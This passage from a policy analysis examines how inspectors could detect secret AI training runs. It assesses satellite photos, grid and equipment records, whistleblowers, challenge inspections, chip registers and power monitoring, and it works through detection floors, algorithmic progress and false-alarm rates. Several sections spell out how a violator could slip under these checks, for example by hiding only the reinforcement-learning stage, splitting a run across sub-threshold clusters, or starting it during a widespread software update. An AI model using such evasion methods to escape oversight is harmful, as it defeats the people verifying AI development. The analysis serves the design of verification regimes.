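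Colossus also provides the closest real example of catching undeclared equipment from above. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In April 2025, aerial photographs from a flight commissioned for the purpose showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October shows 12. People caught the violation by comparing an image with a legal document, as a verifier would, but they already knew which building to fly over.

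Utility records could help find unknown sites. A utility will almost certainly need to plan for a new customer that wants 40 MW, and often for one that wants 4 MW. A customer that wants 0.4 MW looks like many other businesses. Cryptocurrency mines would be especially easy to mistake for AI data centres, because they also run racks of computers day and night. A government that is hiding a site can keep its connection out of the records, or avoid the public grid by building beside a power station.

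Equipment orders are another lead. Besides chips, a large cluster needs fast network switches, optical links, cooling equipment and transformers. A verifier could look for buyers of network and cooling equipment who have no registered chips. There is a precedent for this in the Additional Protocol, which already requires states to report exports of some specialised nuclear equipment.

Tracking purchases of supporting equipment also works better for large sites. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 290 H100s needs only 37 servers, and the switches and cables for those would not stand out among ordinary sales. An order to equip 29,000 chips would stand out more, but legal data centres place orders of that size too. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips, which makes sense here because chips are much more specialised than anything else the site needs.

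### Insiders

An insider can report a hidden run even if it draws too little power for outsiders to notice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections as one method for verifying claims about advanced AI.

Larger projects are still more likely to be reported, because they involve more people. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 99% for 500 people, 63% for 100 and 10% for ten. These figures are illustrative and probably too high, since an operator with something to hide will choose people it trusts.

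To learn what makes people come forward, Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The results often appear as ranges because some facts are unknown:

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
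| Acted at least partly for moral reasons | At least 87% |
| Met retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |
| Lost their jobs unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The figure for anonymity probably understates how often whistleblowers seek it, because famous cases are less likely to involve anonymous people. Two of the four people in the sample who obtained anonymity later lost it. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, with good computer security at the office that receives the reports.

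They also recommend rewards, although money seems to have motivated only 27% of the people in the sample. Only four of the 30 reported through a process that could have paid them, so the cases are weak evidence of what rewards would achieve. A review of experiments, which is better evidence, found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI unless the penalties are very large.

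Existing AI laws would keep such rewards small. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so an SEC-style reward would be at most $300,000, a poor return for a senior AI researcher who might never work in the field again. Larger penalties would allow larger rewards for reporting companies. If a government ran the hidden site, there might be no penalty to share, so the reward programme would need its own fund. Protection would then matter more than money, and Beri and Baker suggest witness protection and American visas for people who report from abroad.

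Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say only 30 to 50 employees handle the tips, which means at least 500 tips each. An AI office could sort its tips faster if it asked for details that inspectors can check, such as an address or a chip's serial number.

None of this gives a detection rate, because the sample includes only people whose reports became known and can't show how many secret projects no one reported. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but even that could be too late for a 100-day run. Half of the whistleblowers reported first to someone inside the organisation, which at a hidden site might mean telling the people responsible.

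### Intelligence and challenge inspections

As in nuclear safeguards, a verifier would depend on intelligence agencies for many of its leads. But agencies are reluctant to reveal how they know something, and other governments may suspect them of political motives. A tip is more persuasive if the verifier can confirm it with commercial satellite images or an inspection.

An inspection of an undeclared site needs legal authority. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This rule avoids long arguments over whether the evidence is good enough. Yet in the convention's first 25 years, no state demanded a challenge inspection, probably in part because an accusation strains diplomatic relations and is embarrassing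 if the inspectors find nothing.

The suspected state can also refuse an inspection. In 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea, partly on the strength of American satellite images. North Korea's refusal was informative, but it kept the inspectors out. North Korea also announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors would have to reach hidden AI sites sooner than nuclear ones, because a training run leaves no traces to swab and the 37 servers needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP would fit in a lorry. Inspectors who arrived a few days later might find only heavy power cables and an unusual amount of cooling. A site with 29,000 chips has more than 3,600 servers, so emptying it would take much longer, and satellite images might show the lorries.

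### How much a government could hide

*AI 2040*, a scenario from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, is the most detailed attempt to combine these methods. It describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040.

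The two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. A supplement to the scenario estimates that China could hold back 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, though American officials might still have strong suspicions. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both countries act competently.

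The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The usual assumptions about utilisation and power then give:

| Case | H100-equivalents hidden | FLOP in 100 days | Power if all were H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end, 0.1% | 200,000 | 6.9 × 10^26 | 280 MW |
| Hidden project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 700 MW |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 5.2 × 10^27 | 2,100 MW |
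| High end, 1.4% | 2.8 million | 9.7 × 10^27 | 3,900 MW |

Newer chips would draw considerably less power, but even a fraction of these amounts would make a single site detectable in satellite photographs. The scenario therefore involves a Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric dam, and its conclusion is that the project would probably fail. A dam would help a violator because it supplies power without the public grid, and because a river carrying 1,000 cubic metres a second could absorb 700 MW of heat while warming by less than 0.2°C. But a verifier who knew the river's flow might notice that the dam was sending too little electricity to the grid.

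Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, gives a slightly more pessimistic figure in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that the two countries could trace 98.5% of chips and that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI capable of giving China a decisive advantage. He argues that a hidden project would progress slowly because it would have far less computing power than the legal ones. His argument depends on the hidden project being unable to make up the difference with better algorithms.

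Even if the argument is right, it gives little reassurance about enforcing a law against agentic training. The low end of the estimate, 200,000 H100-equivalents, is almost 700 times what a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs. The agreement in the scenario could tolerate that much hidden hardware because it aims to prevent superintelligence, but a ban on much smaller agents could not.

A project that needs a decade is also easier to catch. The median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents that China could divert does not account for the chance of later detection. If the verifier had, for illustration, a 20% chance of finding the site each year, it would have an 89% chance over ten years but only about a 6% chance over 100 days. The chances in different years would not be independent, but a short run still gives the verifier much less time.

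One member of the scenario's team has said that a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be found even with existing kinds of evidence, though the team is less sure of this. The scenario assumes great confidence by 2040 that no such project exists, thanks to lie detectors and better ways to verify AI work without exposing secrets. Reliable lie detectors don't exist, so this confidence partly depends on someone inventing them. The team also says that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

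### Who judges the evidence

Officials may dismiss even good evidence if they don't want to believe it. They have to decide whether a warm warehouse justifies an inspection, or whether a gap in the chip accounts is a clerical error, and those who have staked their careers on an agreement may prefer the innocent explanation. The AI Futures Project says its own plan could fail in similar ways, including through regulators who defer too much to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to succeed.

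The best reply is that a government that broke the agreement could lose the hardware it needed to benefit from cheating, whoever judged the evidence. Under the plan, each side would keep its newest computers where the other could reach them. This might well deter deliberate cheating, but it does much less to stop an official who sees an ambiguous report from deciding to wait.

The agreement could set a rule in advance that requires an inspection whenever two kinds of evidence point to the same site, such as an unexplained power connection and a credible tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly does this, because it lets inspections proceed unless a large majority objects. But a state must first demand an inspection, and no state did so for 25 years.

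## How better algorithms shrink the run that must be caught

Chip counts, power meters and satellite photographs work better for detecting large training runs than small ones, and the run needed to reach a given level of ability keeps getting smaller. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares two language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model performed better with about a tenth of the compute, roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A verifier able to detect only runs above 10^24 FLOP would have caught a secret attempt to train the older model but missed one to train the newer model.

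Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Its growth rate, g, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. If training a model to a given capability took 6 × 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 10^24 this year, g is 6. Better training data also count towards g, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

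### Three estimates of the yearly fall

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from models built between 2012 and 2023. The results measure how well each model predicts the next word in standard collections of text. The researchers started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as the model grows and sees more data:

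error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. They then let each parameter and each token count for more every year, and looked for the yearly growth that best matched the results. It implies that the compute for a given error halved about every eight months, so g is about 3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out anything gained from reinforcement learning.

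Predicting the next word is also a poor guide to whether a model can write software or solve maths problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single capability score, C. They related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. When b rises, a developer can reach the same C with less compute, and the yearly saving is

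g = e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

To find k, the researchers needed models that differed only in size, and they had enough data for just three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a g of about 6. This estimate depends heavily on k. g is 4 using only the Llama 2 models and 20 using only the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range with statistical error is 1 to 50.

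Aaron Scher's estimate for MIRI uses a simpler method. He took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives g at that score. Across these scores, the median g is 16, and a weighted average, using weights he chose himself, is about 60. Taking other research into account, he puts the likely rate at 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

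### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catching up, or reaching a capability that someone has already demonstrated. Followers know the goal is possible and can train on text generated by the leading model. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excludes models known to have learned from a larger model in this way, so it is closer to measuring progress by the leaders. For a hidden run, catching up is usually the relevant case, because capable agents already exist to copy.

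The data are also thin. Scher's slopes range from about 2× to 30,000× per year, depending on the score. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and got 44× instead of 60×, with the median still at 16×, and the critic withdrew that claim.

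The critic still thought the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. But the two nearly agreed in their forecasts about a particular model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2025. Scher expected that a year later somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a g of 20. The critic's forecast was 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a g of 13.

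A deeper problem is that some improvements save more compute in bigger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates this effect by extrapolating from old and new designs trained at several small sizes. It estimates that all the progress between 2012 and 2023 may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 at 10^16 FLOP, but by a factor of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. Most of the larger saving came from switching to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and from better balancing a model's size with its training data.

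If this is right, growing budgets explain some of what looks like steady invention, and g would fall if budgets stopped growing. But the evidence is limited, because the models had no more than 29 million parameters, which makes the extrapolation very long, and the experiments tested neither better data nor reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

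Epoch AI's review gives a rough guess of about 10 for g, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, once post-training (the stages after pre-training, including reinforcement learning) is counted. A g of 3 is probably too low for catching up because it ignores post-training, and even Scher's critic agreed with him on that. A verifier can't safely assume anything more about the upper end.

### From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

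If g stays constant, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

and the time for the requirement to fall from one level to another is

t = ln(old level ÷ new level) ÷ ln g

Suppose that an agent capable of serious harm takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, or about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The requirement then falls as follows:

| g | Halving time | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 2 years | H100s for 100 days, after 2 years | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
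|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 3,200 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 800 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | about 110 | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 8 | 1.1 years |

A fall from 29,000 chips to a single server in two years is hard to believe. The formula assumes the same g at every scale, and it is least reliable at small scales. Ho and colleagues made that assumption in 2025 because they lacked the data to test it, and they note that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, the decline would start fast and then slow down.

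The price of a run falls faster than the FLOP it needs, because chips improve too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research showing that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. With a g of 3 and chips improving at that pace, the same capability would cost just under $8 million two years later, which many more companies could afford.

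The starting figure of 10^26 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much compute makes a run dangerous. If the true figure today is 10^25, all the times in the last column halve. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model's training stayed under a compute limit does not show that the limit addresses the risk. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that the size of a pre-training run is only sometimes a proxy for danger, and that agreements may eventually have to focus on post-training or inference.

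### When most of the training is legal

The table assumes that the operator has to hide the whole run. If it declares the pre-training as exempt and hides only the reinforcement learning, the run to catch is

hidden FLOP after t years = share × compute needed today ÷ g^t

where the share is the fraction of the total that has to be reinforcement learning.

Few developers publish that fraction. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements, reporting the chip time used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter base model took 1,120,912 hours on H100s. Turning it into a reasoning model, mostly through reinforcement learning, took another 96,561 hours, or 8% of the total. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 4%.

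Forty H100s could do the reinforcement learning for the larger model in 100 days. They would fill five servers and draw about 56 kW.

In FLOP, the added stage looks smaller still. To the earlier rule of thumb of 8 FLOP per parameter per token, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adds another 2 if the developer also runs a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Olmo's update program processed about 18.7 billion tokens, so the arithmetic comes to

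8 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.87 × 10^10) ≈ 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

or 6.0 × 10^21 with the frozen copy. At 40% utilisation, the base model took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. On these rough figures, the stage used 8% of the chip time but less than 0.5% of the FLOP. The true FLOP count is probably somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out any attempts that the developers generated and threw away.

The two shares differ so much because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Morrison and colleagues report that generating attempts took about eight times as long as the matching update, so the chips doing the updates sat idle about 75% of the time. Overall utilisation was less than 2%. Low utilisation helps a verifier who counts chips or measures power, because the operator needs 40 H100s for work that one or two could do at 40% utilisation. But a rule written in FLOP would miss the whole stage,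 which falls below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which even MIRI's draft treaty starts to require reports. A limit in chip-hours would make more sense for reinforcement learning.

A hidden project might need much more chip time than its final run uses. Experiments and failed attempts made up 91% to 93% of the chip time that Olmo's developers spent on reinforcement learning. A project with the same proportion of experiments and failures would need 1.1 to 1.4 million H100-hours, or 450 to 575 chips for 100 days. But Olmo's developers have published their training details, so a later project could skip many of the experiments.

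Olmo 3 is also not a dangerous agent, and its training concentrated on problems whose answers a program can check. Training on long tasks with many steps may take a larger share of compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher says he believes that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models up to 2025, with Grok 4 as an exception, but he doesn't defend this in detail.

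The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may also grow with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Larger models in the same experiments gained almost nothing from extra reinforcement learning on one measure, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Neither percentage is a safe guide for a model thousands of times larger.

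The table below applies the measured 8% and the experimental 32% to the same fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, counting only the part that the operator has to hide:

| g | Everything hidden | 32% hidden | 8% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |

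These times assume that reinforcement learning gets more efficient at the same rate as the rest of training, but nobody has good data on that. Epoch AI found only scattered figures, including an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic that efficiency triples each year, for which the company gave no reasoning.

An operator trying to avoid detection could probably make the hidden share smaller than an ordinary developer would. The experiments tested which split of a fixed compute total between pre-training and reinforcement learning gives the best model, treating both as equally easy to obtain. For a violator, though, extra pre-training is legal, while extra reinforcement learning adds to the risk of being caught. In the experiments, a weak starting model limited what reinforcement learning could achieve at low budgets, so a violator may do better by first using a lot of compute to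 pre-train a better predictor. How well this would work with a predictor built to Bengio and colleagues' design is unknown, since its training data would be quite different from an ordinary language model's.

### Distillation and extra computing at inference

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Someone could similarly use recordings of an existing agent at work to train a model to predict the agent's next action. This might produce an agent without any reinforcement learning, and listing the method as prediction in a register would be accurate.

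Much of the compute for distillation goes into running the teacher model, which the law would allow as inference. Olmo's developers used 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to generate training data, compared with 1.5 million for all the final training runs, though the supercomputer's chips are slower than H100s.

Developers can also get more from a small model by running it longer on each problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but at a much higher cost per answer. Some of the gain in Scher's figures comes from this extra running time, because he used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting.

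Scher thinks the cost of running a model matters little for catastrophic risks, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic replied that costs do matter for the hardest tasks that models can do today. The critic's point offers verifiers some hope, because if an agent needs many chips to be useful, inspectors can look for those chips even after training has ended.

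### Whether defenders stay ahead

The same progress also helps developers who obey the law. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, where everyone gets more capability from the same budget. The developers with the most compute should therefore reach each new capability first, including dangerous ones. They can then warn governments and build defences, such as tools that find software weaknesses before attackers do.

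By the formula, the leader's head start over a group with a hundredth of its compute is roughly 4.2 years if g is 3 and 1.1 years if g is 60. The leaders' budgets have also been growing faster than everyone else's, which lengthens their lead.

The argument holds only if the leaders keep getting useful improvements without reaching a ceiling, and if defence is possible at all. Pilz and colleagues accept that some fields may favour the attacker. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

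A ban on agentic training would weaken this reply considerably. If lawful developers train no powerful agents, they won't be the first to learn what such agents can do, and the first such agent might be a hidden one. They could still use large predictors for defence, but they would lose most of the warning time.

### Whether a hidden project gets the gains

A more optimistic reply is that a hidden project benefits only from methods it knows about. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019, but released almost no such information about GPT-4 four years later. New methods then spread mainly through leaks, employees who changed jobs, and independent discovery.

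This assumes that every capable developer keeps its secrets and that the hidden project has no good researchers of its own. Both assumptions seem doubtful. Alibaba published the parameters of the two Qwen models, and anyone who downloads a published model benefits from its efficient training without knowing how it was done. A government's hidden project could also recruit experts or steal a model. The AI Futures Project's plan counts on any hidden project making slow progress, so it depends heavily on methods staying secret.

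Gundlach and colleagues offer a different reason for optimism, which is that builders whose compute is small by a large laboratory's standards gain much less from new algorithms. But a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be about 77 times the size of the typical notable model of 2023 in their calculation, so it should already get most of the benefit they describe.

### Restricting research

A government could try to slow algorithmic progress itself. MIRI's draft treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because a few people can develop an idea on a small number of chips and write it down in a few pages. It also couldn't withdraw methods that are already public.

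Limits on compute might themselves slow the discovery of better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that an improvement that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. If so, a cap on all large training runs would give a verifier more time.

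A law that exempts predictors would lose much of this benefit. Exempt developers could still test new designs at any scale, and many of the resulting improvements in pre-training would be just as useful for building agents. To slow these improvements, the law would have to limit exempt training as well, which would directly hinder the harmless research the exemption is meant to protect.

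## Setting a detection threshold that can be met

An agreement to limit AI training needs a legal limit, above which an undeclared run is a violation. It also needs a realistic estimate of the detection floor, the smallest run that inspectors can expect to find. The two numbers can differ. A treaty can ban runs of 10^24 FLOP even if inspectors would usually miss one, because the ban gives governments grounds to act if an employee reports a violation. But a government that has given up training AI agents will care more about the floor, because its rivals could carry out almost any run below it undetected.

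### Comparing the methods

The table gives the figures for the main methods in FLOP over 100 days, assuming hidden chips run at 40% utilisation. The figures for compute accounting, energy totals and the power rhythm are for a known cluster of 10,000 H100s, and would be ten times as high for 100,000.

| Method | Detection floor (FLOP in 100 days) | Time to detection | Main source of error | Basis for the floor |
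|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe on every chip | 3.5 × 10^21 | Seconds | Hidden training in the reference recording | Measured on one chip, then extrapolated |
| Cloud reports on customers with over 750 H100s | 2.6 × 10^24 | Days, if providers report promptly | Several customers with one secret owner | Assumed |
| 3,000 random checks a year on a register of 1,000,000 chips | 3.5 × 10^24 | Up to a year | Chips missing from the register | Calculated |
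| Power rhythm, one meter per cluster | 6.9 × 10^24 | Hours to a day | Declared training with the same rhythm | Simulated |
| Energy total | 5.1 × 10^24 at best, no useful limit at worst | End of the accounting period | Energy used per operation | Measured on single chips, then extrapolated |
| Grid connections and heat | 10^25 | Months | Other heavy users of electricity | Rough judgement |
| Compute accounting | 1.4 × 10^25 | End of the accounting period | Utilisation | Assumed error of 5 points |
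| Satellite photographs | 1.2 × 10^26 | Months, often before training starts | Similar-looking buildings | Study of two known sites |
| World chip inventory | 1.0 × 10^27 to 5.5 × 10^27 | Years | Secret resale | Estimated from smuggling cases |
| Insiders | No fixed size | Weeks to years | Loyal or frightened staff | Case studies, with no detection rate |

The inventory row shows how much computation the chips that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled into China could perform, so it describes export controls rather than a purpose-built register. The power-rhythm figure is the smallest share of a cluster that the researchers tested, so the smallest detectable share may be lower.

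Only the current probe can detect training runs smaller than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody has tried it on thousands of chips at once. At hidden sites, where the verifier can't install a probe, the smallest detectable run is about 10^25 FLOP at best, unless an insider reports it.

The detection floor for photographs may also be too optimistic. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that data centres below 100 MW are less likely to be reported and could add up to a lot of AI computing. A single 100 MW site full of H100s could do about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

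Time to detection matters almost as much as size. *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI (Daley, 2026), argues that a regime that finds a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. If inspectors spread 3,000 chip checks evenly over a year, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 missing chips by the end of the year, but only about a 56% chance within the 100 days of the run.

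The 100-day unit also understates what a patient operator could do. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calculates that developers today gain nothing by training for longer than about four and a half months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake theirs. If a strict treaty slowed progress, that limit would rise to about two years. The same hidden chips could then perform more than seven times as much computation as in 100 days, though informants and inspectors would also have longer to find them.

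### Combining methods

If several methods fail independently, the chance that they all miss a run is the product of their separate chances:

chance of a miss = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they call "largely independent". The technical layers are security features built into chips, taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer on its own would miss half of all violations. If the layers were fully independent, together they would miss only 1.6%.

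However, Baker and colleagues expect violators will be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. With only the other three layers in use, the chance of a miss rises to 12.5%.

The layers also share weaknesses. Taps and sensors would probably need small, trusted clusters of computers to analyse their data, so a state that secretly compromised those computers could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A small, disciplined team also gives intelligence agencies fewer people to recruit and fewer messages to intercept.

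If c is the chance that one shared weakness defeats every layer, then

chance of a miss = c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the team is small and loyal enough to defeat all three personnel layers. The chance of a miss then rises from 12.5% to 39%. Adding more methods that depend on people talking could not bring it below 30%.

A verifier should therefore prefer methods that fail for different reasons, even if each is fairly weak. If a loyal team leaks nothing, a factory's records can still show that chips are missing, and if a sales record is forged, a technician can still report what she installed. Combining methods helps much less when a run is below every method's detection floor. Six methods that each had a 1% chance of detecting it would have only about a 6% chance together.

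The verifier also has to decide how many alarms should trigger an inspection. Suppose three independent methods each catch half of violations and have a 1% false-alarm rate. If any single alarm is enough, inspectors catch 87.5% of violations but visit about 3% of honest sites. If they wait for two alarms, they visit 0.03% of honest sites but catch half of violations.

### False alarms across 1,000 clusters

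A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per cluster per day produces about one false alarm a day across 1,000 clusters, or about 365 a year, even though an honest operator with one cluster would face an alarm only about once every three years. Someone has to follow up every alarm, because a real violation would look the same at first.

The staff needed are affordable. If each follow-up takes six days of an inspector's time and an inspector works 220 days a year, ten inspectors can handle all 365 of them. Keeping the inspectors alert could be harder. If five clusters a year hosted a hidden run and the monitors caught 90% of them, only about one alarm in 80 would be genuine. Inspectors who have found nothing on dozens of visits may not look very hard on the next one.

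False alarms would probably also come in bunches. If 200 sites installed the same software update, it might change their power use and set off 200 alarms in a day. The inspectors would then have to decide whether to visit all 200 or accept the update as the explanation. A violator who knew that an update was coming could start a hidden run on the same day.

A stricter alarm threshold could cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.002% a day, which would let the verifier monitor 50,000 clusters with the same number of false alarms. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, this would raise the detection floor by only about 23%. Real errors tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the floor would probably rise by more. The verifier would also need years of recordings from honest sites to measure a rate as low as 0.002%.

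### The smallest cluster to register

A lower registration limit means more clusters to monitor. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Rahman, who works at MIRI, models large training runs spread over many sites that are each below that limit, and finds them feasible at extra cost. The draft forbids such runs, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that a ban isn't always enforceable.

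In response, MIRI has added a memory limit. Owners would also have to register any cluster with a total of more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This fast memory is attached to AI chips and holds the model during training. Some chips have much more of it than an H100 for the same speed, so a limit on speed alone lets a small site hold a larger model than MIRI intended. With both limits, a violator would have to train a smaller model or use more sites.

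MIRI says that the memory limit would force a violator to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost. Rahman gives the same increase in sites but puts the added cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates come from simulations at the same institute, which extrapolate from much smaller experiments. Under either estimate, the limit would make evasion more expensive and easier to notice, but not impossible.

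Rahman also rates the other countermeasures. These ratings are judgements, not test results:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
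| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Chip tracking works particularly well against runs scattered across sites. Spreading a run out wastes computing power, so the violator needs more chips, and each one has to be missing from the register.

Scattering a run also makes informants more likely, because technicians have to install and maintain equipment at every site. One informant or one inspection could expose the whole network. Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites in a coordinated operation, because the remaining sites might otherwise continue the run.

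MIRI concludes that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. This seems reasonable for the largest runs, which MIRI expects to need tens of thousands of sites. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer sites and people, so there would be much less to find. Rahman is also more cautious about states, rating no countermeasure higher than medium against them.

### How many lawful owners a low limit would burden

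Rahman expects the proposed memory limit of 1,280 GB to exempt most lawful users from registering. Research workstations usually have four to eight chips, and a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of high-bandwidth memory. Rahman writes at one point that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, but this contradicts the proposed limit and must be a slip.

Even a 1,280 GB limit looks low for newer chips. By Rahman's own hardware figures, eight of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks have 1,536 GB of memory and are as fast as 18 H100s. An ordinary server holds eight chips, so a laboratory could exceed both limits by buying one newer server. The number of owners affected would then rise every year as they replace worn-out equipment, even if nobody builds larger clusters.

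Nobody seems to have counted the clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for at most 1.4 million such clusters, but the true number must be much lower because huge data centres hold most of the chips. If small clusters held 1% of the stock and averaged 50 H100-equivalents each, there would be about 4,400 of them. If they held 5% and averaged 30, there would be about 37,000. These shares are guesses, but they suggest that the limit would affect thousands or tens of thousands of lawful owners.

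At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, monitoring all those clusters would produce between 1,600 and 13,400 false alarms a year. MIRI's draft would reduce that number by moving the chips into fewer monitored sites.

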